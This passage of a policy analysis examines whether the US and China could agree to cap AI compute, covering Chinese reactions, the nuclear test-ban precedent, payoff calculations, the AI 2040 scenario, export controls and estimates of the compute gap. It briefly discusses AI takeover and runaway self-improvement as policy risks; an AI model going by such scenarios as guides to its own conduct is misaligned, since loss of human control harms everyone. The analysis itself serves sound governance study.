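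Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Chinese officials face this question: if the United States wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Because Amodei's plan kept the controls, the September reactions don't show whether China would sign if the controls were lifted and both countries faced the same limit. Nothing else on the public record shows this either.

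### Chinese voices for limits and red lines

The closest thing to a Chinese response to a symmetrical proposal is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. It is sceptical of the proposal in Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, to create an option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

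Only some of the researchers' objections concern an existing lead. They write that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would prolong Anthropic's advantage, which would lock in a lead between companies rather than countries. They note that Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days before publishing the report, and that it reportedly had engineers at the US National Security Agency helping to plan offensive cyber operations. They also doubt that a pause would work, because a company could keep training in a private data centre, outsiders would struggle to detect new methods, and negotiations might take so long that several generations of models would come and go before an agreement. In their view, no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. If that is right, equal terms would not be enough to bring in either China or the United States.

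In May, after the Beijing summit, researchers at the same Fudan centre were more hopeful about narrower agreements. They saw value in a shared understanding of "bottom lines", or things that neither country would let AI do, such as help terrorists attack the financial system. They also thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Countries can agree on bottom lines without agreeing on how many chips each may have.

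Some of China's best-known computer scientists have gone further. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, joined Western scientists in recommending that governments register models above a certain level of ability and monitor large data centres. A compute cap would need this kind of monitoring, but the group did not propose a cap.

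The same series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The first was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, who was then dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian is vice dean. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed an international call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

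These scientists were speaking for themselves, but their signatures show that accepting limits is not a purely American position and that respected people in China can support a ban in public. A ban on dangerous abilities would also avoid much of the lock-in objection. Unlike a freeze on chips, which would stop both countries where they are, it would let the country behind keep advancing toward the limit while the leader waited there.

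### The nuclear test ban

China has faced a comparable choice before. In 1959 the Soviet Union, then its main supplier of nuclear technology, refused to hand over a prototype bomb. Four years later the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The three powers had already carried out hundreds of tests, while China had yet to carry out its first, and a first test is easier above ground. In a statement on 31 July 1963, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" and accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly".

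The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty set the same rule for every country, but it would have held China back more than the countries that wrote it. China never signed it, and tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

In 1992 China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had long denounced as discriminatory. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a bomb before 1967, so China could join as one and keep its arsenal. In 1996 China conducted its last nuclear test and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. By then it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand.

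China was still far behind the United States in tests and warheads when it signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, but it had enough weapons to deter an attack and enough test data to maintain them. It also wanted to avoid the diplomatic damage of holding out when most countries supported a ban. China seems to have signed after reaching a level it considered sufficient, which differs slightly from the usual lesson that it rejects limits until it has caught up.

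That makes the precedent encouraging for a cap in one respect, since China might not insist on having as many chips as the United States before it signed. But it is hard to decide how many chips would be enough. A few hundred warheads that can survive a first strike may deter an enemy with thousands, but more compute continues to bring better models, more research and more output, and nobody has identified a number of chips beyond which a rival's advantage stops mattering. Compute also has civilian uses throughout the economy, so China would give up far more economically by ending the growth of its data centres than it did when it stopped testing bombs.

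China is also much closer to the leader in AI than it was in nuclear weapons in 1963, when it had no bomb. Its companies already sell models that compete with American ones, and it would help write a shared cap rather than receive one from others. These differences weaken the comparison between 1963 and an equal ceiling set well above the compute China has now. The comparison holds up better for a freeze, because the country with less compute would again be giving up the means of catching up.

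Thirty-three years passed between China's rejection of the partial ban and its signature of the full one. Supporters of a slowdown think the most dangerous period in AI may come within a few years, so there may not be time to wait for China to feel secure enough. Later talks on warheads suggest a quicker route, in which the stronger side makes cuts. In 2020 Fu Cong, China's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join negotiations with the United States and Russia if the Americans came down to China's level. He presumably knew that they would refuse. Applied to compute, his condition would require the United States to cut down to an equal ceiling, which is an even harder demand than letting China grow.

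### What China would need from a treaty

If the lock-in argument is the main obstacle to China's agreement, a cap would have to leave China room to grow. A ceiling for both countries equal to today's American stock would do that. Setting a higher limit for the United States at first and narrowing the gap on fixed dates could also work, though China would have to trust the United States to honour the later stages. A cap that permanently allowed the United States four or five times as much compute as China would not overcome the objection, even if it gave American developers the time for safety research that Amodei wants.

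The second term would be relief from export controls, and the form of the relief would matter. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. They describe an offer from around the time of the Beijing summit in May, when Washington had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips each to around ten Chinese companies, or about 750,000 chips at most. But the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any of them. The researchers concluded that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing infrastructure on a supply it considered unstable.

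A treaty that relied on American export licences would have the same weakness, because Washington could withdraw them after China had accepted the ceiling. China would have better protection if the treaty guaranteed deliveries, or if it gave China access to chipmaking equipment so that its own factories could fill the allowance. Equipment would be the more durable concession, because Chinese factories would keep their new capacity after the treaty ended. It would also be harder for Washington to make, because American critics fear that lasting capacity.

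If Washington offered only a freeze, or an equal ceiling with export controls still in place, Chinese leaders who shared this reading would prefer no cap. They could still agree to keep humans in command of weapons, test models jointly or keep dangerous systems away from criminals, since none of these would lock in the balance of compute. If Washington offered an equal ceiling and reliable access to chips, their response would help show whether they object to lock-in or to any limit. But China might refuse even that offer because it did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

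## The case that one cap can leave both countries better off

Both the American and Chinese objections to a cap concern how it would change the gap between the two countries. But the gap is the wrong measure if racing to build powerful AI could end in disaster for everyone, because a country that loses ground to its rival under a cap may still be better off than it would have been in the race. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) also reject the idea that one side must beat the other.

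### When each country should prefer a cap

An invented example shows how dangerous a race has to be before a cap becomes the better choice. A disaster that ruins both countries, such as losing control of AI, scores 0. The other scores apply only if no disaster happens. An uncapped race scores 100 for the United States and 60 for China. A freeze at current chip stocks keeps the gap but slows both countries, so it scores 90 for the United States and 48 for China. An equal ceiling ends the US lead and gives China room to grow, so it scores 80 for the United States and 72 for China. The example also assumes that a 10% risk of disaster remains under either cap.

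| | Value to the US if no disaster | Value to China if no disaster | Risk from racing above which the US prefers the cap | Risk from racing above which China prefers the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped race | 100 | 60 | | |
| Freeze at current stocks | 90 | 48 | 19% | 28% |
| Equal ceiling | 80 | 72 | 28% | Prefers it even at zero |

The American threshold for an equal ceiling comes from comparing two expected values. With a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the ceiling is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. A race with a probability p of disaster is worth 100 × (1 − p), which drops below 72 once p is above 28%. In general, a country should prefer a cap when

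p > 1 − (1 − q) × C / R

where q is the risk that remains under the cap, C is what the cap is worth to that country if no disaster happens, and R is what a safe race is worth to it. The rival's score does not appear in the formula.

If the risk from racing is above 28%, both countries should accept either cap. Below 19%, the United States should reject both. Between those figures, the United States would accept only the freeze and China only the equal ceiling, which resembles the present dispute. They could still make a deal in that range: at 25%, for example, both would be better off than if they raced under a ceiling halfway between the two caps, worth 85 to the United States and 60 to China.

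The result depends on some large assumptions. The disaster has to hit both countries no matter who causes it, and the cap has to make it less likely. Both countries also have to keep the agreement, and neither can be sure the other will. And both have to consider disaster much worse than losing the race. An American leader who thought Chinese dominance almost as bad as disaster, and expected an equal ceiling to lead to it, might score that ceiling at 50 instead of 80. The American threshold would then rise from 28% to 55%.

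Two closely matched countries can both gain from calling off an AI race, even if AI itself is harmless. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a truce 60. If the countries are evenly matched, racing is worth 50 to each, so both gain from the truce. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 90 to it, so it should refuse the truce.

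Goldstein and Salib accept that this changes if each AI advance speeds up the next. Each step ahead is then worth more than the last, and the leader has reason to race harder the further ahead it is. Their argument is therefore strongest if the American lead is small and hard to extend, and weaker if Anthropic is right that compute will bring a growing advantage as AI systems take over AI research.

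What governments do will depend on how large they think the risk is. VOA reported that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A president who put the risk from racing at 5% should reject both caps in the table. Chinese leaders may not be giving this kind of disaster much thought either. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that China's leaders want AI to boost a wide range of industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities.

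### A verified mutual halt

Pause advocates want both countries to stop developing more powerful AI, with inspections, until researchers know how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty takes this approach. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a rougher limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres may be built. Even this could delay self-improving AI considerably, because it would need a huge amount of new capacity. The proposal gives no figure for either country, so its effect on the ratio of their compute is unclear.

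Continuations also predicts that a cap would benefit both countries economically, even if it averted no disaster. Businesses are years away from making full use of today's models, while each new generation costs more to build. If everyone slowed down, AI companies could earn more from what they already have. China would have time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports, and the United States could repair its energy policy. But a limit on new data centres could slow the spread of AI through the economy, and Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care most about that spread.

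A common objection to a complete and permanent halt is that it would not last. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects such a halt to collapse within years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries are worse. The longer the halt lasted, the more time a secret project would have to build superintelligence. Supporters can answer that every year of delay is valuable in itself, and that letting research continue risks someone finding methods that need far less compute.

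### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China agree to delay it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a 5 to 20% chance of something like this happening. Even if it did, he would expect about a 15% chance of catastrophe.

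Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how it unfolds. In the late 2020s an American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. After a temporary pause, training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on what models can do. Both countries raise that ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI systems are at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work out how to control smarter ones.

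This is a shared limit on ability, and compute keeps growing beneath it. In the scenario in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 10 to 1.75. Forethought calculates that total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, which means American compute would still grow more than 4,000-fold, while Chinese compute would grow 25,000-fold. The United States would also lose much of its lead in methods, because companies would have to publish their frontier research.

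In the scenario, China agrees because it shares American fears and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique, questions whether Chinese leaders would see it this way. China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI would bring the country down. In a reply, one of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have much less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't see the danger in a gap of a few months, but added that the United States would then have more reason to.

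Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse, and that Beijing would regard a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. In the payoff example, this corresponds to a race risk between 19% and 28%, where each country rejects the other's preferred cap. Friedman's objection would be much weaker if both governments came to believe the risk was much higher.

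Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, runaway self-improvement would be much faster than if there had been no deal. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, ten times as much compute makes it about five times as fast. After a collapse in 2033, it would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and after one in 2040, about 600 times. If racing would almost certainly have ended in disaster, the extra speed adds little danger. But if the risk from racing was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept self-improvement slow, the deal could make disaster more likely.

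In the scenario, each country could destroy the other's newer data centres if the other cheated, because the American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, within the rival's reach. That would leave the older chips in storage, in the original ratio of ten to one. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the data centres, since the other would retaliate and both economies would suffer enormously. China would also keep the published algorithms. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination, but it leans towards stopping the growth of compute first and letting software improve slowly, which would be closer to a stock cap.

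### Talks about pace

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress proposed only that the two governments begin to discuss how fast AI should develop. It argued that such talks need a shared interest in avoiding disaster, not trust. An out-of-control AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Chinese leaders probably think such a system is more likely to come from an American company that is rushing than from their own labs. If they do, slowing American developers would be worth something to China even if its own developers had to slow down too.

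The Center wanted the governments to set up a hotline, define which security threats would justify slowing down, and create a working group on pacing. They would also declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public, and the presidents would issue a joint statement. Some safety methods might be worth sharing even if China gave nothing in return, because Americans are safer if Chinese models are safer. The September summit produced an incident channel but no public commitment to discuss pace.

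### Whether export controls make a deal more likely

Americans who want a deal with China disagree about whether export controls make one more likely. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest case that they do. He argues that China will not accept real limits as long as it believes it can catch up. He thinks much tighter controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, and that Chinese leaders, fearing American AI, would then welcome talks that put even modest limits on it.

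McGuire's best evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva. The United States sent technical experts to explain the risks both countries faced, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology. The episode also suggests that the controls hurt China, which they must do to work as leverage.

Anthropic also thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists a longer lead as a way to gain leverage in international talks. The podcast host Rob Wiblin expects stronger controls to improve the American position in any treaty negotiations. He thinks most members of both parties in the Congress elected in November probably support such controls.

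In the payoff example, leverage works by making the race worth less to China. If tighter controls cut that value from 60 to 50, China would accept a cap worth 48 at a risk of about 14% instead of 28%. But a freeze signed after the controls had widened the gap would probably be worth less than 48 to China, so pressure works better if Washington offers a cap with room to grow. A longer lead also makes racing more attractive to the United States, so McGuire's strategy might make China willing to negotiate but give Washington less reason to sign.

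The opposing view is that export controls convince Beijing that any deal is meant to contain China. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that calls for a slowdown came across in China as an American attempt to stay ahead, and the Chinese reactions in September fit that account. The best evidence, though, is that since Washington began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, China has made no public offer to limit its compute and has worked to replace American chips. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent attributed the low number of H200 orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. China had responded to the Soviet Union in much the same way, by building the bomb without Soviet help.

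AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls have slowed China's progress but only postpone very powerful Chinese AI. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively few chips. If the controls only buy time, the leverage they give Washington will shrink, so Washington should use it early.

The years since 2022 are a poor test of either view, because the controls had large gaps and Washington was not offering to lift them in return for a cap. It could keep the controls as leverage and promise to relax them under a treaty. That would give China a reason to sign and some evidence that the US was not trying to contain it permanently. McGuire rules this out. He wants export controls kept off the agenda altogether, so China would remain under pressure and be unable to bargain for relief.

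### Slowing down alone

The United States might be able to begin without China's agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes rules that the US government could impose on American companies alone. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers. A longer-term rule might reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another rule could let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Eventually, independent assessors could hold each company to a maximum level of risk. None of these rules limits how many chips a company may own, so the American advantage in compute could keep growing.

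The argument for going first, which ChinaTalk made, is that Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less American work to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. *America First* makes a similar argument but calls it speculative because nobody has good data on how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American laboratories now use.

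The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% if the United States regulates well while staying ahead of China. Kokotajlo's figure for the shared plan is 15%, so on these numbers slowing alone would achieve a little over half of the reduction in risk that the shared plan would. These are guesses made for different purposes, but they suggest that acting alone could be worthwhile and still leave a strong reason to seek a deal. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about one year if the United States acts alone.

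The main objection is that slowing down now would use up the United States' one-year lead, leaving it no such margin later, when the models were more dangerous. Bessent considers the lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close, though officials would have to notice in time. It also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. Racing ahead might therefore give China the most powerful models almost at once, while slowing down to improve security could preserve more of the lead.

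The group is divided on whether aggressive slowing should start today. Its members agree that it should start by the time AI can do all the work of human programmers, which their central estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Kokotajlo now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. That would partly meet the condition CCTV set before the September talks, that Washington show its rules bind American companies too. But if China had caught up in the meantime, it would have less reason to accept.

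## How large the American lead in compute is

A cap "at current levels" requires agreement on what those levels are. Published estimates put American compute at five to more than 25 times Chinese compute. Most of that spread arises because some estimates count chips already installed, while others count chips made this year, money spent or the size of a single site. The date of the estimate also matters, because the world's stock of AI chips roughly triples in a year.

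### Installed chips

The most widely quoted estimate is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. It comes from Epoch's 2025 dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers. The AI Futures Project made the same estimate for 2024 and expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. The bank MUFG still presented the split as current in its newsletter, *The AI Weekly*, in February 2026.

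But these percentages cover only the supercomputers Epoch knew about. *US vs China*, a website that compiles data on the two countries, estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world total. It also reports that in March 2025 the known American systems equaled 850,000 H100s and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. Counting the missing Chinese systems would shrink the American lead, but the dataset also misses most American systems, so nobody can tell whether it overstates or understates the lead.

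Epoch has since tried to count chips instead of supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from estimates of how many chips each manufacturer sold, then assigns them to owners using company accounts and analysts' reports. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That is about 14 to one, excluding smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rented abroad. In October 2026 Epoch added an estimate of where chips are, using customs records and Chinese production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly seven to one.

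The familiar figure of ten to one lies between these two. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used it in 2025 to compare the two countries' total computing power. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) also put the ratio at roughly ten in April, with the true value probably between nine and twelve.

### Smuggled and rented chips

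A single set of estimates can produce ten to one, eight to one or five to one. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every way in which Chinese companies get compute:

| Source of Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Ratio if the US has 14 million and China has everything down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 15 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 10 |
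| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 8 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 5 |

The American figure of 14 million is 70% of a world total of about 20 million, in line with Epoch's estimate of what the five big American companies own. Counting other American owners would raise all four ratios somewhat. If American companies own some of the rented chips, the American total also includes those chips, and removing them from it would lower the last ratio slightly.

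China's total is about 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague got nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving users. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork.

Smuggling is hard to count because the only cases on record are those that investigators or journalists found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up alleged cases totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, then estimated how many went undetected, assuming a detection rate of 10 to 80%. It also made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handled. Together, the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute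 at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

Rented chips are also hard to count. ChinaTalk considers them the most uncertain part of its total and gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies don't publish how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* they don't appear to tell the US government either. All these figures predate the American rule of November 2026, which made such rentals harder and may have reduced the total since.

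### What counts as one chip

Even a perfect list of chips would not settle how large the lead is, because H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip can perform in theory. Huawei's 910C, its best chip in 2025, counts as about three-quarters of an H100 in ChinaTalk's totals, but McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a test by DeepSeek researchers in which it performed 60% as well as an H100. One reason is Chinese software, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training.

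Counting in H100-equivalents understates how useful some of China's chips are for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls by making it slower at arithmetic while keeping its memory fast. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may be better than an H100 at inference. A count based on inference would therefore show a smaller American lead than one based on training.

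China's official compute figure is also ambiguous. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 manages about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and about two with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The official total could therefore mean 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, or only 800,000. A treaty would have to specify the number format as well as the chip count.

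### New chips each year

The United States looks further ahead in new chips than in installed ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Chinese output would be 1 to 4% of American output in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, repeated the 2026 figure to a Senate committee in June. He compared 62,000 to 160,000 Huawei chips, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's much faster B300, with 6.89 million from American companies. His source was an October 2025 IFP report, so the widely quoted 1 to 2% is a forecast made before 2026 began.

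In the middle case of McGuire's December 2025 forecast, Huawei makes just under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In his high case, Huawei makes twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025 and keeps expanding rapidly, but that raises the figures only to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic used these same high-case figures in its scenarios for 2028.

The most detailed recent estimate, which Epoch AI updated in September 2026, is at the high end. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's margins of error.

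Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. China makes little of it, and export controls restrict supplies from abroad. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 that use a slower kind of memory and about half a million that rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly after that, but by then Huawei's slower processors would limit it more than memory would. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

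Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. By ChinaTalk's count, other Chinese companies supplied more than a fifth of the computing power in Chinese-made chips. The comparison leaves out even more computing power on the American side. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year. But the comparison also counts chips that Nvidia sells to buyers outside the United States. If only 70% of Nvidia's output went to American owners, the ratio of new American compute to Huawei's would be about 18 instead of 26.

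Imports could change China's position much faster than its factories can. IFP estimated in 2025 that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Astral Codex Ten, using the same analysis, put this at ten times if smuggling continued at its usual rate. IFP expected the advantage to shrink to less than four times if Washington approved the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip designed for China. Washington never approved it, but did approve sales of the older H200. IFP (2026) calculated in March that the new rule might allow up to a million chips, about four times China's own production for the year. That implies China would produce roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Epoch now expects from Huawei alone.

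### Spending, data centres and training runs

Spending is easier to check than chip counts because it appears in company accounts. McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. The AI Futures Project put the ratio for spending on AI chips in 2025 at only about four. The American lead in private AI investment is 23 to one, but that figure excludes state money and includes much besides chips.

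A dollar also buys different amounts of compute in the two countries. Epoch assumes that Huawei's newest chip will cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Equal spending would therefore buy less training compute in China but perhaps similar capacity for some kinds of inference. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, though Epoch expects the company to fall further behind Nvidia in computing power.

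Epoch AI uses satellite images of an individual data centre's cooling equipment to estimate its power use, and then works out how many chips that power could support. Its *Huawei Horinger* put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate rests on assumptions about which chips are inside and how full the racks are, and China might have a larger site that outsiders haven't identified. Such estimates can also go out of date quickly. Horinger's capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March to 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August.

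Companies rarely disclose the size of their largest training runs, so this comparison is the weakest and relies on estimates of what each site could do. Running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations and Colossus 2 about 3.6 × 10^27. The actual gap could be wider, because Chinese chips are harder to use together for training, or narrower, because a Chinese developer could train on Nvidia chips elsewhere. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

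### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose that compute in both countries grows by the same factor every year. China reaches today's American level once its own compute has grown by the compute ratio, so

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of ten means a lag of about 2.5 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and about 1.4 years if it grows five-fold. A ratio of five means 1.8 years or one year. Faster growth makes the lag shorter because it takes less time to cover the same multiple.

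The length of the lead in years depends as much on the growth rate as on the ratio. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for the installed total, and at that rate a ratio of ten equals 1.9 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about four-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and McGuire gives 4.2-fold a year for the largest training runs since 2018. Astral Codex Ten converts a ratio of ten to one into "about a 1-2 year time advantage", which fits these higher rates.

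The assumption of equal growth is also doubtful. If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and Chinese compute only 1.6-fold, the United States would have passed China's present level 2.5 years ago, but China would need almost five years to reach the present American level. The ratio between them would rise from ten to nearly 16 within a year. Epoch's ownership data suggest that the gap has been widening in roughly this way, since China's share of world compute has fallen over time. Under a freeze, the formula gives no answer, because a country that adds no chips would never reach the other's level.

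### Why the models are only months apart

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are much shorter than the lead in compute. Epoch's average is seven months, McGuire gives eight, the AI Futures Project four to eight and Amodei six to twelve. On Arena, the American lead fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in early 2023 to 2.7 in March 2026. Arena probably understates the gap, because many users ask questions that both models can answer well. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, which was somewhat too early judging by the measures other than Arena.

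China can be two years behind in chips but only seven months behind in models partly because developers also improve their methods. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful each year, the combined effect is the same as growing compute nearly 13-fold a year. Under the lag formula, a tenfold compute advantage is then a lead of about 11 months. The factor of three is only an illustration, but with it the formula gives 13 months for the top American developers' 16-fold advantage, which matches the Institute for Progress's figure. The calculation assumes that both countries' methods are equally good and improve at the same rate.

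Copying shortens the lag further, by about half on ChinaTalk's earlier estimate.

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put two-thirds of its 15% into a single project while the leading American company had 15 to 20%, the American lead would be no more than two to one. If China's share is nearer 10%, as Epoch now estimates, the same concentration would make the lead two or three to one. Under a stock cap, a country could therefore still greatly strengthen its best developer by reallocating chips it already has.

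Much of the American compute advantage goes to uses that rankings of the best models don't measure. Epoch finds that the top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs search engines, advertising and other services, or is rented to customers. RAND expects the compute advantage to play a large part in transforming the economy as well as in technological leadership. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a gap far closer to the one in chips than to the one in model quality.

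### Choosing a baseline

If a treaty set allowances in proportion to the compute each country had, it would have to settle these measurement choices. The next table shows how much compute China could have for every 100 units allowed to the United States.

| Measure | Date | Compute ratio | Chinese allowance per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
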